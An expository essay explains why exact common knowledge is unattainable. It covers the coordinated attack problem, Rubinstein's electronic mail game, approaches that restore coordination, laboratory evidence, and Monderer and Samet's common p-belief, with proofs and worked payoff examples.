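# Why exact common knowledge is unattainable: coordinated attack, the electronic mail game and common p-belief

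## The coordinated attack problem and why messages cannot create common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group of people or computers when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis coined the term in 1969 in a study of conventions, and the economist Robert Aumann brought the idea into game theory in 1976. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) uses traffic lights as an example. A driver who goes on green relies on other drivers knowing that red means "stop", and they rely on her knowing that they know it.

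Many kinds of joint action appear to need common knowledge. But in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved that messages cannot produce it if they may get lost or if there is any doubt about exactly when they arrive. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that a lack of common knowledge can matter even to players willing to act on good odds rather than certainty. In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined a probabilistic approximation to common knowledge that people can reach and that supports coordination.

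### Knowledge, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Halpern and Moses start from a person's history, meaning the information she began with plus everything she has observed since. She cannot distinguish two situations if her history is the same in both. She knows a fact if it is true in every situation she cannot distinguish from the actual one. Whatever she knows is therefore true, because the actual situation is one of these, and her knowledge can change only if her history does. Under this definition, she knows everything that follows from her evidence, whether or not she has worked it out. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because they apply even to perfect reasoners.

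Eφ means that everyone in the group knows the fact φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and E^kφ, called mutual knowledge of order k, repeats "everyone knows" k times. Common knowledge, Cφ, holds when E^kφ holds for every k.

These conditions can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each possible situation and a line between two dots whenever some member of the group cannot tell them apart. Eφ holds at a dot if φ is true there and at every dot one line away. E^kφ holds if φ is true at every dot within k lines. Cφ holds if φ is true at every dot that a chain of lines of any length can reach, so a single reachable dot where φ is false rules out common knowledge of φ, even if it is a thousand lines away.

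There is a second reading of C, which does without the endless list. Cφ holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and Cφ:

Cφ ≡ E(φ and Cφ)

This looks circular, but we can treat it as an equation, X ≡ E(φ and X), which several statements X solve, including any statement that is always false. Common knowledge is the weakest solution, the one that all the others imply; logicians call it the greatest fixed point. Halpern and Moses think this reading is closer to how common knowledge arises in life. People who hear a public announcement enter a situation in which everyone knows the fact and knows that they are all in that situation, rather than learning infinitely many facts one by one.

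Two consequences of the fixed-point reading do most of the work in the proofs below:

- If a fact is such that everyone knows it whenever it is true, then it is common knowledge whenever it is true. (Everyone knows it, so everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up.)
- If even one member of the group cannot tell two situations apart, then φ is common knowledge in both of them or in neither. The reason is that when φ is common knowledge each member knows that it is, and nobody can know this in one situation without knowing it in the other.

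### What a public announcement adds

The muddy children puzzle shows why the difference between Eφ and E²φ matters. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same moment.

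Both say no the first time, because each sees mud on the other. The second time both say yes. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from the father's words that the mud was on him, and said yes to the first question. He said no, so her forehead must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice.

The father told the children something both could already see, that at least one forehead was muddy. Call this fact m. Both children knew m beforehand, so Em held, but E²m did not, because Alice did not know that Bob knew m. For all she knew, she was clean, in which case Bob saw no mud and could not rule out that nobody was muddy. In the drawing, one line connects "both muddy" to "only Bob muddy", because Alice cannot tell them apart. A second line connects "only Bob muddy" to "nobody muddy", where m is false, because Bob cannot tell those apart. Once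 the announcement removes "nobody muddy", m is true at every remaining dot and is therefore common knowledge.

If the father had asked his question without first making his announcement, both children would have kept answering no forever. Bob would have said no even if he had seen a clean forehead, so Alice could have learned nothing from his answer. Telling each child privately would not have helped either. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, E^(k−1)m holds before the father speaks but E^k m does not, and that the muddy children need E^k m to answer yes to the kth question. The father therefore gives them more than they need, since a finite order of mutual knowledge would be enough, and for Alice and Bob that order is two.

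### Two generals and one messenger

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray 1978) introduced a problem for which no finite order of mutual knowledge is enough. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. If both attack at the same time they win, but if only one attacks, the enemy destroys it. The generals, A and B, have made no plan, so neither will attack without communication. They can communicate only by messenger, who normally takes an hour to make the trip but may get lost or be captured. The question is how long the generals will take to coordinate an attack if every trip that night goes smoothly.

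Suppose A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, and A will not risk attacking alone. So B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement got through, and if it did not, A will stay in camp. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A would be the one in doubt. Halpern (2018) notes in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that the depth of the generals' knowledge increases by one each time the messenger gets through. However many times he does, the last sender still does not know that the last message arrived.

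No cleverer scheme gets around this. A short induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack proves that no number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee that an attack will be simultaneous.

1. With no deliveries, neither general attacks. That is how the problem begins.
2. Suppose k deliveries are not enough, and suppose that under some scheme k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. His history is the same either way, so he would also attack if the enemy had caught the messenger.
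3. The scheme is supposed to rule out lone attacks. The other general must therefore attack in that case too, without having received the last message.
4. But then k deliveries were enough after all, which contradicts the supposition.

The last message could have gone missing, so nothing can depend on it. Once it drops out, the message before it is the last.

### Why the generals never attack

The induction shows that the generals cannot coordinate an attack, but it does not fully explain what they lack. Halpern and Moses explain this in two steps. They assume that each general follows a deterministic protocol, a rule that determines his action from his history and the time on his clock. A protocol is correct if no general ever attacks alone under it.

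The first step is their Proposition 4, which states that whenever generals who follow a correct protocol attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose both attack at some moment. In any other situation that A cannot tell from this one, A has the same history and so also attacks. Because the protocol is correct, B must be attacking there too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, since this is true in every situation A cannot rule out. The same argument applies to B. So whenever both attack, both know that both attack, and by the first of the two consequences above, the attack is common knowledge.

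The second step concerns any system in which delivery is not guaranteed, which Halpern and Moses define by two conditions. First, it is always possible that no message gets through from now on. Second, a party who has heard nothing for a while must consider it possible that nobody else has heard anything in that time either. Their Theorem 5 shows that a fact is common knowledge at a given time in an actual course of events if and only if it is common knowledge at that time in a silent one, which has the same starting point and clock readings but in which no message has arrived.

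The proof removes deliveries one at a time, starting with the last. Suppose B received the last message. A has heard nothing since, so A cannot tell this night from an otherwise similar one on which that message was lost. By the second consequence, a fact is common knowledge on both nights or on neither. The proof then removes the next-to-last delivery, reasoning from the viewpoint of whichever general did not receive it, and continues until no deliveries remain. These steps form a chain of lines in the drawing, from the night on which every messenger arrived to the night on which none did.

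On the silent night the generals do not attack, so it is not common knowledge that night that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, it is not common knowledge on any other night either, so by Proposition 4 they never attack. The only correct protocols are therefore those under which neither army ever attacks (Corollary 6).

Under Theorem 5, facts can still become common knowledge, but only if they would have done so without messages. If both generals can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The theorem does not depend on common knowledge involving an infinite list. Fagin and colleagues point out that for agents with a limited number of internal states, Cφ is equivalent to E^kφ once k is large enough, and the theorem holds for those agents as well. Such agents cannot attain even some finite order of mutual knowledge through messages, roughly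 the order at which they can no longer keep track of the levels. Idealised generals with unlimited memory can reach E^kφ for any k if enough messengers survive, but even that does not let them attack.

Real generals might accept an attack in which the second division joins some time after the first. Halpern and Moses showed in their Proposition 10 that nobody attacks even under a protocol that guarantees only that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. This is because a general who attacks would also have attacked if the last message to his colleague had been lost. The colleague would then eventually have to attack without it, so the deliveries can again be removed one by one.

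### Reliable messages that arrive at an uncertain time

Even if no message is ever lost, messages still cannot create common knowledge when there is no upper limit on how long they may take to arrive. A message that has not arrived yet looks the same as one that never will, and Halpern and Moses extend Theorem 5 to this case with essentially the same proof. The result is more surprising when delivery time has a tight limit.

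Their example concerns what two processors, R2 and D2, know and when they know it. Any message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly δ seconds, and both processors know this from the start. R2 sends a message that doesn't say when it was sent.

D2 knows that R2 sent the message as soon as it arrives. R2 has to allow for the slow case, and so cannot be sure that D2 has it until δ seconds after sending. D2 can work this out. But for all D2 can tell, the message arrived instantly and R2 sent it only a moment ago, so D2 has to wait δ seconds from receipt before being sure that R2 is sure. R2, in turn, must allow for D2 having received the message δ seconds late and then having waited another δ. That makes 2δ from the time of sending before R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows. The pattern continues:

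| Time since R2 sent the message | Levels of "R2 knows that D2 knows" |
|---|---|
| less than δ | 0 |
| δ | 1 |
| 2δ | 2 |
| kδ | k |

Each further level of knowledge takes another δ, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the processors never attain it. A faster channel does not help, because even if δ is one nanosecond and the processors gain a billion levels in a second, infinitely many remain.

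Timing matters this much because common knowledge must begin for everyone at the same instant. If one party knows that a fact is common knowledge, then it is, and so the other party knows this too. Both parties' histories must therefore change at the same moment, but R2 and D2 have no moment that they can both identify.

Halpern and Moses generalise the example to systems with temporal imprecision. Roughly, these are systems in which one party's experience could always have run slightly later, relative to everyone else's, without anybody being able to notice. By their Theorem 8, a fact is common knowledge in such a system at a given time if and only if it was common knowledge at time zero. The proof again uses a chain. The others cannot tell the actual course of events from one in which a single party runs slightly behind, and that party cannot tell this second course from the actual one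 a moment earlier. These two links lead from the present to a moment before it, and repeating them leads back to time zero.

Halpern and Moses argue that practically every real system has temporal imprecision, since a little uncertainty about when each machine started and how long messages take is enough to produce it. They conclude that, formally speaking, "even people cannot attain common knowledge of any new fact!" This applies to the father's announcement too. Each child takes a small, unknown time to hear and understand it, so strictly speaking m never becomes common knowledge, and the solution to the puzzle given above assumed for convenience that it does. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) add in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that, on the standard definition, two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of the deal, and nothing first mentioned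 in an online meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. They treat this as a reason to revise the definition for settings where knowledge changes over time.

### What the theorems leave open

In the R2-D2 example, uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. If both processors knew that a message always takes exactly δ seconds, its sending would be common knowledge δ seconds later, however large δ is. If the delay is uncertain but the processors share a clock, R2 can write the time of sending into the message. Since both know that the message arrives within δ seconds, its sending becomes common knowledge when the clock reaches that time plus δ.

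These exceptions cover less than they seem to, because a system with temporal imprecision lacks a perfectly shared clock. Fagin and colleagues note, however, that whether a system has temporal imprecision depends on how finely one describes time. A model that counts in minutes may have none even if a model of the same events in nanoseconds does. They suggest using the coarse model whenever it gives the right answer to the question being asked. If the muddy children each need between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in a remark, they still say yes at the right question, so crediting them with common knowledge does no harm. The coarse model would mislead if the puzzle required them to answer at precisely the same instant. That seems right, and it means the practical importance of Theorem 8 varies a good deal with the task.

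Another objection is that sensible generals would simply attack. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, imagines a general who sends seventeen messages in one night, each announcing an attack, and must then explain to the Queen why he stayed in camp. In experiments on close variants of the problem, many people choose the equivalent of attacking after a handful of messages. Lederman traces the prediction that the generals will not attack to an easily overlooked assumption that they have common belief in each other's rationality, where a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. If they instead have only mutual belief in each other's rationality up to some finite order, however high, there are models in which both generals are rational and attack without common belief that they will.

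This objection does not refute Corollary 6. Halpern and Moses ask for a protocol that excludes lone attacks in every possible situation, and generals who follow one can, by construction, rely on each other to any depth. Lederman's generals have no such guarantee, and one who attacks after the fourth message runs some risk of attacking alone. The objection does undermine the inference from "no protocol is certain to work" to "reasonable people would not attack".

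If the generals accept a small risk of one attacking alone, they can use other protocols. Halpern and Moses remark that under some protocols, if one general attacks, the other will do so with high probability, but they leave the details to the reader. In one such protocol, A decides to attack at dawn and sends three messengers by separate paths, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has a 0.01 chance of failing, independently of the others, A attacks alone only one time in a million. Independence is a large assumption, though. Messages in computer networks often fail because of congestion, which can stop all the copies together, and Halpern notes that the probability of congestion is extremely difficult to characterise.

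The odds are much worse if an opponent, rather than chance, picks which messages get lost. The generals can then randomize their decisions, provided the opponent chooses without seeing the random results. An algorithm in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) limits the probability of a lone attack to 1/r after r rounds of messages. Each general counts how many levels of "the other has heard" he has reached, and the two counts never differ by more than one. One general secretly draws a threshold between 1 and r and includes it in his messages, and each general attacks if his count has reached it. They disagree only when their counts differ and the threshold equals the higher one.

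*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) gives a proof that no protocol can do better. The generals must stay put when no messages arrive and attack when all of them do, and a chain of possible nights connects these two cases. Coin tosses can spread the switch from staying to attacking along that chain but cannot remove it. Under the worst pattern of lost messages, the chance that one general attacks alone is therefore one in ten with ten rounds and one in a hundred with a hundred rounds.

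Whether a general should accept a risk of one in ten, or one in a million, depends on what he stands to gain from a joint attack and lose from a lone one. Halpern explains that the original problem deliberately leaves out these gains and losses because the generals share the same aims, and the question was only whether they could coordinate over an unreliable channel.

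## The electronic mail game: many confirmations, no coordination

The coordinated attack theorem applies to generals who demand a plan that can never leave one of them attacking alone. Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) drops this demand. Each player chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, and so will take a risk when the odds are good. Messages seldom go missing, and the players usually exchange dozens of confirmations, yet they still act as if they could not communicate at all.

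### The game

Rubinstein's players are two people at computers, but the game is easier to follow with generals. Conditions favour an attack with probability π, which is less than 1/2. The payoffs depend on the conditions and on what both generals do:

| | Conditions favour an attack | Conditions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | M each | 0 each |
| Both stay in camp | 0 each | M each |
| Only one attacks | −L for the attacker, 0 for the other | −L for the attacker, 0 for the other |

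L is greater than M, and both are positive. A general who knows that conditions are favourable gets 0 by staying, whatever the other does. If the other attacks with probability q, the expected payoff from attacking is qM − (1 − q)L. This is at least 0 when q is at least L/(M + L), the attack threshold. In the running example, M = 1 and L = 2, so attacking does at least as well as staying only if the general thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to attack.

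Only general A learns the conditions. If they are favourable, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer, which confirms it. A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same small probability ε of being lost, independently of the others, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each general then sees on his screen how many messages his own computer has sent, and decides what to do. With ε = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average, including the one that is lost.

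The possible outcomes form a single line:

| What happens | A's screen | B's screen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions are unfavourable | 0 | 0 | 1 − π |
| A's first message goes missing | 1 | 0 | πε |
| B's first message goes missing | 1 | 1 | πε(1 − ε) |
| A's second message goes missing | 2 | 1 | πε(1 − ε)² |
| B's second message goes missing | 2 | 2 | πε(1 − ε)³ |

Apart from A's 0, every number on a screen fits two neighbouring rows of the table, so a general whose screen shows 5 cannot tell whether his fifth message went missing or the other computer's answer to it did. Each step down the table adds one order of mutual knowledge that conditions are favourable. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual Knowledge of Rationality in the Electronic Mail Game*, prove that the order is one less than the sum of the numbers on the two screens. If both screens show 17, the generals have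 mutual knowledge of order 33.

### Why neither general attacks

Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which A stays in camp when conditions are unfavourable. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only his own.) In that equilibrium both generals stay in camp whatever their screens show. The proof works down the table:

1. A's screen shows 0. Conditions are unfavourable, and A stays.
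2. B's screen shows 0. Either conditions are unfavourable or A's first message went missing. Because π is below 1/2, the probability that conditions are unfavourable is more than 1/(1 + ε), or 0.99. In that case A stays, so B stays too.
3. A's screen shows 1. If A's message went missing, B's screen shows 0 and B stays. If B's confirmation went missing, B might attack. The probabilities of these two losses are in the ratio ε to ε(1 − ε), so A gives the first of them probability 1/(2 − ε), or 0.5025. Even if B is sure to attack in the other case, A can expect at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, which is about −0.51. A stays and gets 0.
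4. B's screen shows 1. Either B's message went missing, in which case A's screen shows 1 and A stays, or A's second message did. The probabilities are the same as in step 3, so B stays. The same calculation then applies to A at 2, B at 2 and every number after that.

The probability 1/(2 − ε) is always above one half, because an answer can be lost only if the message before it arrived. A more reliable connection therefore makes the exchange longer but doesn't help the generals coordinate. At each message count, the earlier message is still more likely to be the one lost, and the chance that the other general attacks stays below 2/3.

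The argument also depends on the size of L. Strzalecki (2014) notes in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* that step 3 would fail if L were less than (1 − ε)M. With M = 1 and L = 0.9, general A, seeing 1 on the screen, would gain about 0.05 on average by attacking if B attacks on receiving the message. So the lack of common knowledge prevents coordination only when a general who attacks alone loses roughly as much as a joint attack gains, or more.

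Lederman points out that Rubinstein's original payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which both generals attack regardless of conditions. Many later writers remove it by making a general who attacks in unfavourable conditions lose L, even if the other attacks too. In that version, generals who have common knowledge that they are both rational can only choose to stay.

### Which changes bring coordination back

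In his first remark on the theorem, Rubinstein considers a system that stops after one message. This system has an equilibrium in which A attacks whenever conditions are favourable and B attacks whenever the message arrives. When conditions are favourable, A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. B's is 0.99, because B loses nothing by staying in camp when the message is lost.

This works because A learns nothing after sending the message. A gets no answer whether or not the message arrived, so A still assigns probability 0.99 to B having it. In the original game, the lack of an answer means that either the message or its confirmation was lost, which lowers the probability that B has the message to 0.4975.

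Any other limit on the number of messages also allows an equilibrium in which the generals attack, but only when the exchange reaches the limit. If it stops earlier, the same induction shows that neither general attacks. At the limit, the general who sends the last permitted message attacks, and the other attacks if it arrives. A joint attack therefore requires every permitted message to arrive, so when conditions are favourable its probability is 0.99 with a limit of one message and 0.37 with a limit of 100.

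Rubinstein also considered a version in which both generals lose L if only one attacks. A general who stays in camp in favourable conditions now loses L if the other attacks, so the attack threshold falls to L/(M + 2L), or 2/5 in the running example. When A's screen shows 1, A assigns probability 0.4975 to B having received the message, which is now enough for A to attack. In the resulting equilibrium, A attacks whenever conditions are favourable, and B attacks if at least one message arrives. This equilibrium exists as long as ε is below M/(M + L), which is one third here. These payoffs arguably suit the story better, since two generals on the same side would both count the destruction of one division as a loss.

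The result survives other changes. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, shows that it still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. He adds that it may also hold if players choose whether to send a message. However, Coles and Shorrer's *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* finds that players with several channels may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. A player who is unsure which message failed can then infer more from the ones that arrived, whereas correlated losses were purely a danger for the generals who sent three messengers at once.

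### Seventeen on the screen

Rubinstein did not believe that his theorem predicted how people would act. "What would you do if the number on your screen is 17?" he asked. He found it hard to imagine that anyone would stay in camp when ε is small and L is only slightly above M. The case is not rare, since with ε = 0.01 both screens reach 17 about 72% of the time when conditions are favourable. He suspected that the theorem and intuition conflict because the proof uses mathematical induction and people do not reason that way.

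Lederman gives the same reply here as to the coordinated attack problem, that the generals need not have common knowledge of each other's rationality. In his small model of the game, M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, and each general may be bold or cautious:

- A bold A attacks as soon as his screen shows 1. This is irrational, since by his own beliefs he can expect to lose 0.58.
- A bold B also attacks at 1, but rationally. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A is bold, and so can expect to gain 0.37.
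- The cautious types attack once their screens show 2, and are rational to do so.

If both generals are in fact cautious, each is rational and certain that the other is rational, and they attack together once both screens show 2. But A is not certain that B is certain of A's rationality, because B might be the bold type who suspects A of being reckless.

Takamiya and Tanaka show that rational generals can attack together only if their order of mutual knowledge about the conditions is higher than their order of mutual knowledge about rationality. Each order of mutual knowledge of rationality carries the induction one row further down the table, so generals who attack together with 17 on both screens must lack such knowledge of order 33. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee an attack, though Takamiya and Tanaka construct a family of models in which it does.

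How much irrationality do the generals need to suspect? Suppose A's screen shows t, and A is sure that B attacks at t but not that B attacks at t − 1. If A gives probability x to B's attacking at t − 1, the total probability that B attacks is 0.4975 + 0.5025x. This reaches 2/3 when x is about 0.34. In Takamiya and Tanaka's models every rational general has a suspicion of this kind, that the other is one step bolder than he is, and the chain of suspicions ends in a B who attacks even at 0. The longer the chain, the less likely this irrational B has to be. Their formula gives these minimum probabilities for the running example:

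| Count by which every type attacks | Minimum probability that a general is irrational |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 17 | about one in ten billion |

This does much to defend Rubinstein's intuition, since nobody could rule out a one-in-ten-billion chance of irrationality. But it depends on the stakes. If a lone attacker loses 5 instead of 2, the minimum never falls below one half, however long the chain is.

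This solution gives up a definite prediction, since rational generals may attack at a count of 2, at 17 or never, depending on their suspicions. In Takamiya and Tanaka's models, it is also still common knowledge that every type of general attacks by a certain count. They suggest reading this as a "common practice" about how many messages are enough. The generals would have to bring such a practice with them, because the messages cannot establish it.

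Strzalecki follows up Rubinstein's remark about induction by limiting how many steps of reasoning each player can take. A level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general chooses his best response to level 0, and higher levels respond to the mixture of lower levels they expect to face. If everyone expects an opponent exactly one level below, a level-k general attacks only after roughly k/2 messages, so no number of messages is enough for all levels. But if deep reasoners give enough weight to opponents well below them, there is an equilibrium with a finite number of messages after which every level attacks. Roughly, they must put less than (2 − ε)/3, or 0.66, of their belief on opponents nearly as deep as themselves, which leaves at least 0.34 for bolder opponents. Takamiya and Tanaka's generals need the same suspicion that their opponent may be bolder.

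In Strzalecki's model, coordination survives even if some players can reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their true share. But a limited player can never imagine an opponent who reasons as deeply as he does, which is a strange limitation for someone capable of 20 steps of reasoning. The outcome also depends on what level-0 generals do. If they always stay in camp, so does everyone else. If they toss a fair coin, level-1 generals stay.

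Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, shows that imperfect counting can also stop the induction. His payoffs differ slightly from Rubinstein's, but the idea carries over to the running example. Suppose B cannot tell 17 from 18, and A counts perfectly. When B's screen shows either number, four rows of the table are possible instead of two. A's screen shows 17 in the first row and 18 or 19 in the other three. If A attacks from 18 onwards, B gives probability 0.75 to A's attacking. This is above 2/3, so B attacks, which makes it rational for A to attack from 18 onwards. B's confusion of these two numbers is enough to secure coordination at every higher count, including counts that both generals can read without error.

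Dulleck's players remain rational and have common knowledge of their rationality, so he departs less from the standard assumptions than Lederman or Strzalecki. But A has to know where B's counting goes wrong, and B has to know that A knows. In a second version, the chance that a player loses track rises with the count, and Dulleck assumes that this chance is common knowledge, or at least common belief. It is hard to see how two people who had never discussed their counting could know this about each other.

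One can also accept the result. In *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, Morris argues that insights from such puzzles help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty. According to Takamiya and Tanaka, he considers the game a sensible starting point for studying bank runs and currency crises, where people act on what they think others believe.

### What people do in the laboratory

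In 2003 the economist Colin Camerer described an experiment on a version of the game. Subjects played it several times with randomly changing partners, so they could not build an understanding with any one person. The number of messages was capped. Strzalecki reports that in the early rounds very few subjects chose the safe action, and none did after seeing six or more messages. First-time players thus behaved as Rubinstein's intuition suggests, and attacking at 17 is a good bet against such opponents.

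Over later rounds, subjects required more and more messages before taking the risk, until the number they required passed the limit on messages and coordination became impossible. They had abandoned a way of coordinating that even fully rational players could have kept, since a limit on messages permits an equilibrium with attacks. Strzalecki suggests that the subjects may have come to expect deeper reasoning from the people they met, or that they may have come to reason more deeply themselves as they got to know the game. He adds that subjects in similar coordination games have behaved differently, so the drift towards safety may not be general.

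## Common p-belief: the approximation that supports coordination

Generals who exchange a hundred messages have far more orders of mutual knowledge than generals whose computers stop after one message, yet only the latter can coordinate. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of how close two people are to common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), Monderer and Samet proposed a different measure, which keeps the infinite list of orders but replaces "knows" with "assigns a probability of at least p".

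### The definitions and the theorem that connects them

A person p-believes an event if its probability, given her information, is at least p. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

In the system that stops after one message, the event that A's message reaches B is 0.99-evident. Whenever it happens, B is certain of it, and A, who gets no reply either way, gives it probability 0.99.

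Monderer and Samet proved that an event E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone p-believe E. With one message, the arrival of the message is such an event, because both generals then know that conditions are favourable. Favourable conditions are therefore common 0.99-belief whenever the message arrives, and nobody has to check an infinite list. The proof has two halves:

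1. Suppose a p-evident event F has occurred, and that F always makes everyone p-believe E. Everyone p-believes F. Since F guarantees that everyone p-believes E, they must give "everyone p-believes E" at least as much probability as they give F. So everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, which is the second line of the list. Repeating the argument gives every later line.
2. Suppose instead that E is common p-belief, and let F be the event that every line of the list is true. Each line implies the one before it, because people are certain of their own beliefs and so cannot p-believe that everyone p-believes E unless they p-believe E themselves. Everyone gives each line a probability of at least p. Because the lines are nested, the probability that all of them are true is the limit of their separate probabilities, and this cannot be below p. So everyone p-believes F, which makes F the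 p-evident event that the theorem requires.

### Why a hundred messages are no better than one

In the electronic mail game, "conditions favour an attack" is never common p-belief for any p above (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), or 0.4975. Suppose that for some such p there were a p-evident event F such that, whenever F occurred, both generals p-believed that conditions were favourable. F would consist of some of the rows in the table of outcomes.

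F could not include the top row, where A knows that conditions are unfavourable, or the second, where B has received nothing and gives favourable conditions a probability below 0.01. So the first row in F must be further down. One of the generals cannot tell that row from the row above, which is outside F and to which he gives a probability of 0.5025. He therefore gives F a probability of at most 0.4975, and F is not p-evident after all.

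At p = 0.4975, the arrival of A's first message is p-evident, so it makes favourable conditions common 0.4975-belief. The dozens of confirmations that usually follow do not raise this figure.

Whenever both generals attack in equilibrium, each must think the other at least 2/3 likely to attack. Each also knows that he himself is attacking, so a joint attack is 2/3-evident. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Halpern and Moses's result that generals who accept no risk can attack only if their attack is common knowledge. Since A stays in camp when conditions are unfavourable, a joint attack also requires common 2/3-belief that conditions are favourable, which the generals never have.

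The generals can thus coordinate if the attack threshold, L/(M + L), is below 0.4975, but not if it is above. The threshold is at or below (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) exactly when L is at most (1 − ε)M, which agrees with the condition Strzalecki derived from the induction. With M = 1 and L = 0.9, the threshold is 0.474, so the generals can coordinate. They can also coordinate when both suffer from a lone attack, because the threshold is then 2/5. When one general confuses 17 with 18, as in Dulleck's version, the threshold stays at 2/3 but the number it must not exceed rises from 0.4975 to about 0.75.

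### Why strict equilibria survive

An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed his action alone would do worse. When both generals know that conditions are favourable, attacking together and staying in camp together are both strict equilibria. Monderer and Samet showed what can happen when players are unsure of the payoffs. If the payoffs are common p-belief with high probability, for p close enough to 1, then any strict equilibrium of the game with known payoffs can still be played with high probability.

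Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof. Let C be the event that the payoffs are common p-belief. Suppose every player who p-believes C plays his part in the strict equilibrium, and let the remaining choices form an equilibrium given these fixed ones. We then only need to check that the players with fixed choices don't want to deviate. Because C is p-evident, a player who p-believes C assigns probability at least p to the event that the others p-believe it too and therefore play their parts. His own part is strictly best if they all do, so it is still best when p is close enough to 1.

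The payoffs determine how close p must be to 1. For the joint attack, 2/3 is enough, so a system that sends one message per attack would work even if it lost a third of its messages.

The generals need common p-belief only because they decide for themselves. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that agents who follow rules can coordinate without it. Suppose A has orders to attack whenever conditions are favourable, and B has orders to attack after receiving at least one message. If they obey, they attack together in 99% of favourable cases, even with Rubinstein's computers. These orders make A attack even when his screen shows 1. If he decided for himself, he would stay in camp in that case, and the induction would start from there. Morris and Shin therefore expect coordination to be easier for processors running a protocol than for people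 with interests of their own.

Morris and Shin also give an example that the positive result does not cover, because the players have infinitely many actions. Each player picks a point on a continuous scale and wants to be as close as possible to the others, and some points are better for everybody. The players can all choose the best point if it is common knowledge, but if it is only common p-belief, then in every equilibrium of this example everyone chooses one fixed point regardless of which is best, however close p is to 1.

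### "I believe that you believe that I believe"

People often describe common knowledge as an alternating chain: I know it, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. For knowledge, this is equivalent to the "everyone knows" list, but *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that the equivalence fails for p-belief. The paper calls an event iterated p-belief if every such chain of p-beliefs holds for both people.

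His example has six equally likely states, which we can picture as the roll of a die. Ann learns whether the roll is in {1, 2}, {3}, {4} or {5, 6}. Ben learns only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. E is the event that the roll is 3 or less, and p is 0.6.

| Statement | Rolls for which it is true |
|---|---|
| Ann 0.6-believes E | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |
| Ann 0.6-believes that Ben 0.6-believes E | 3, 4 |
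| Ben 0.6-believes that Ann 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |
| Both 0.6-believe E | 1, 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe E | 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe E | none |

If the roll is 3, every alternating chain holds, but E is not common 0.6-belief. Ben thinks the roll is 1, 3 or 4. "Ann believes E" is true for 1 and 3, and "Ann believes that I believe E" is true for 3 and 4, so he gives each of them probability 2/3. Both are true only for 3, which he gives probability 1/3. The steps of an alternating chain are not nested, so a person can find each one likely while doubting that they all hold together.

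The gap between iterated and common p-belief can be very wide. For any p below 1 and any r above 1/2 but no greater than p, Morris constructs an event that is almost always iterated p-belief but never common r-belief. With p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, his construction has about 5 × 10^13213 states, although he proves only that at least nine are necessary. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary situations can produce such a gap. Where one exists, common p-belief determines what players can do in equilibrium, while iterated p-belief matters when players repeatedly adjust their strategies to each other's previous ones.

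### How private information can destroy common p-belief

Morris's second pair of examples is easiest to follow as a variation on the generals' game. Suppose the prior probability of favourable conditions is 0.99, and neither general has any further information. Each general then assigns probability 0.99 to favourable conditions, whether or not conditions are actually favourable. It is therefore common 0.99-belief that conditions are favourable, and the generals can attack together.

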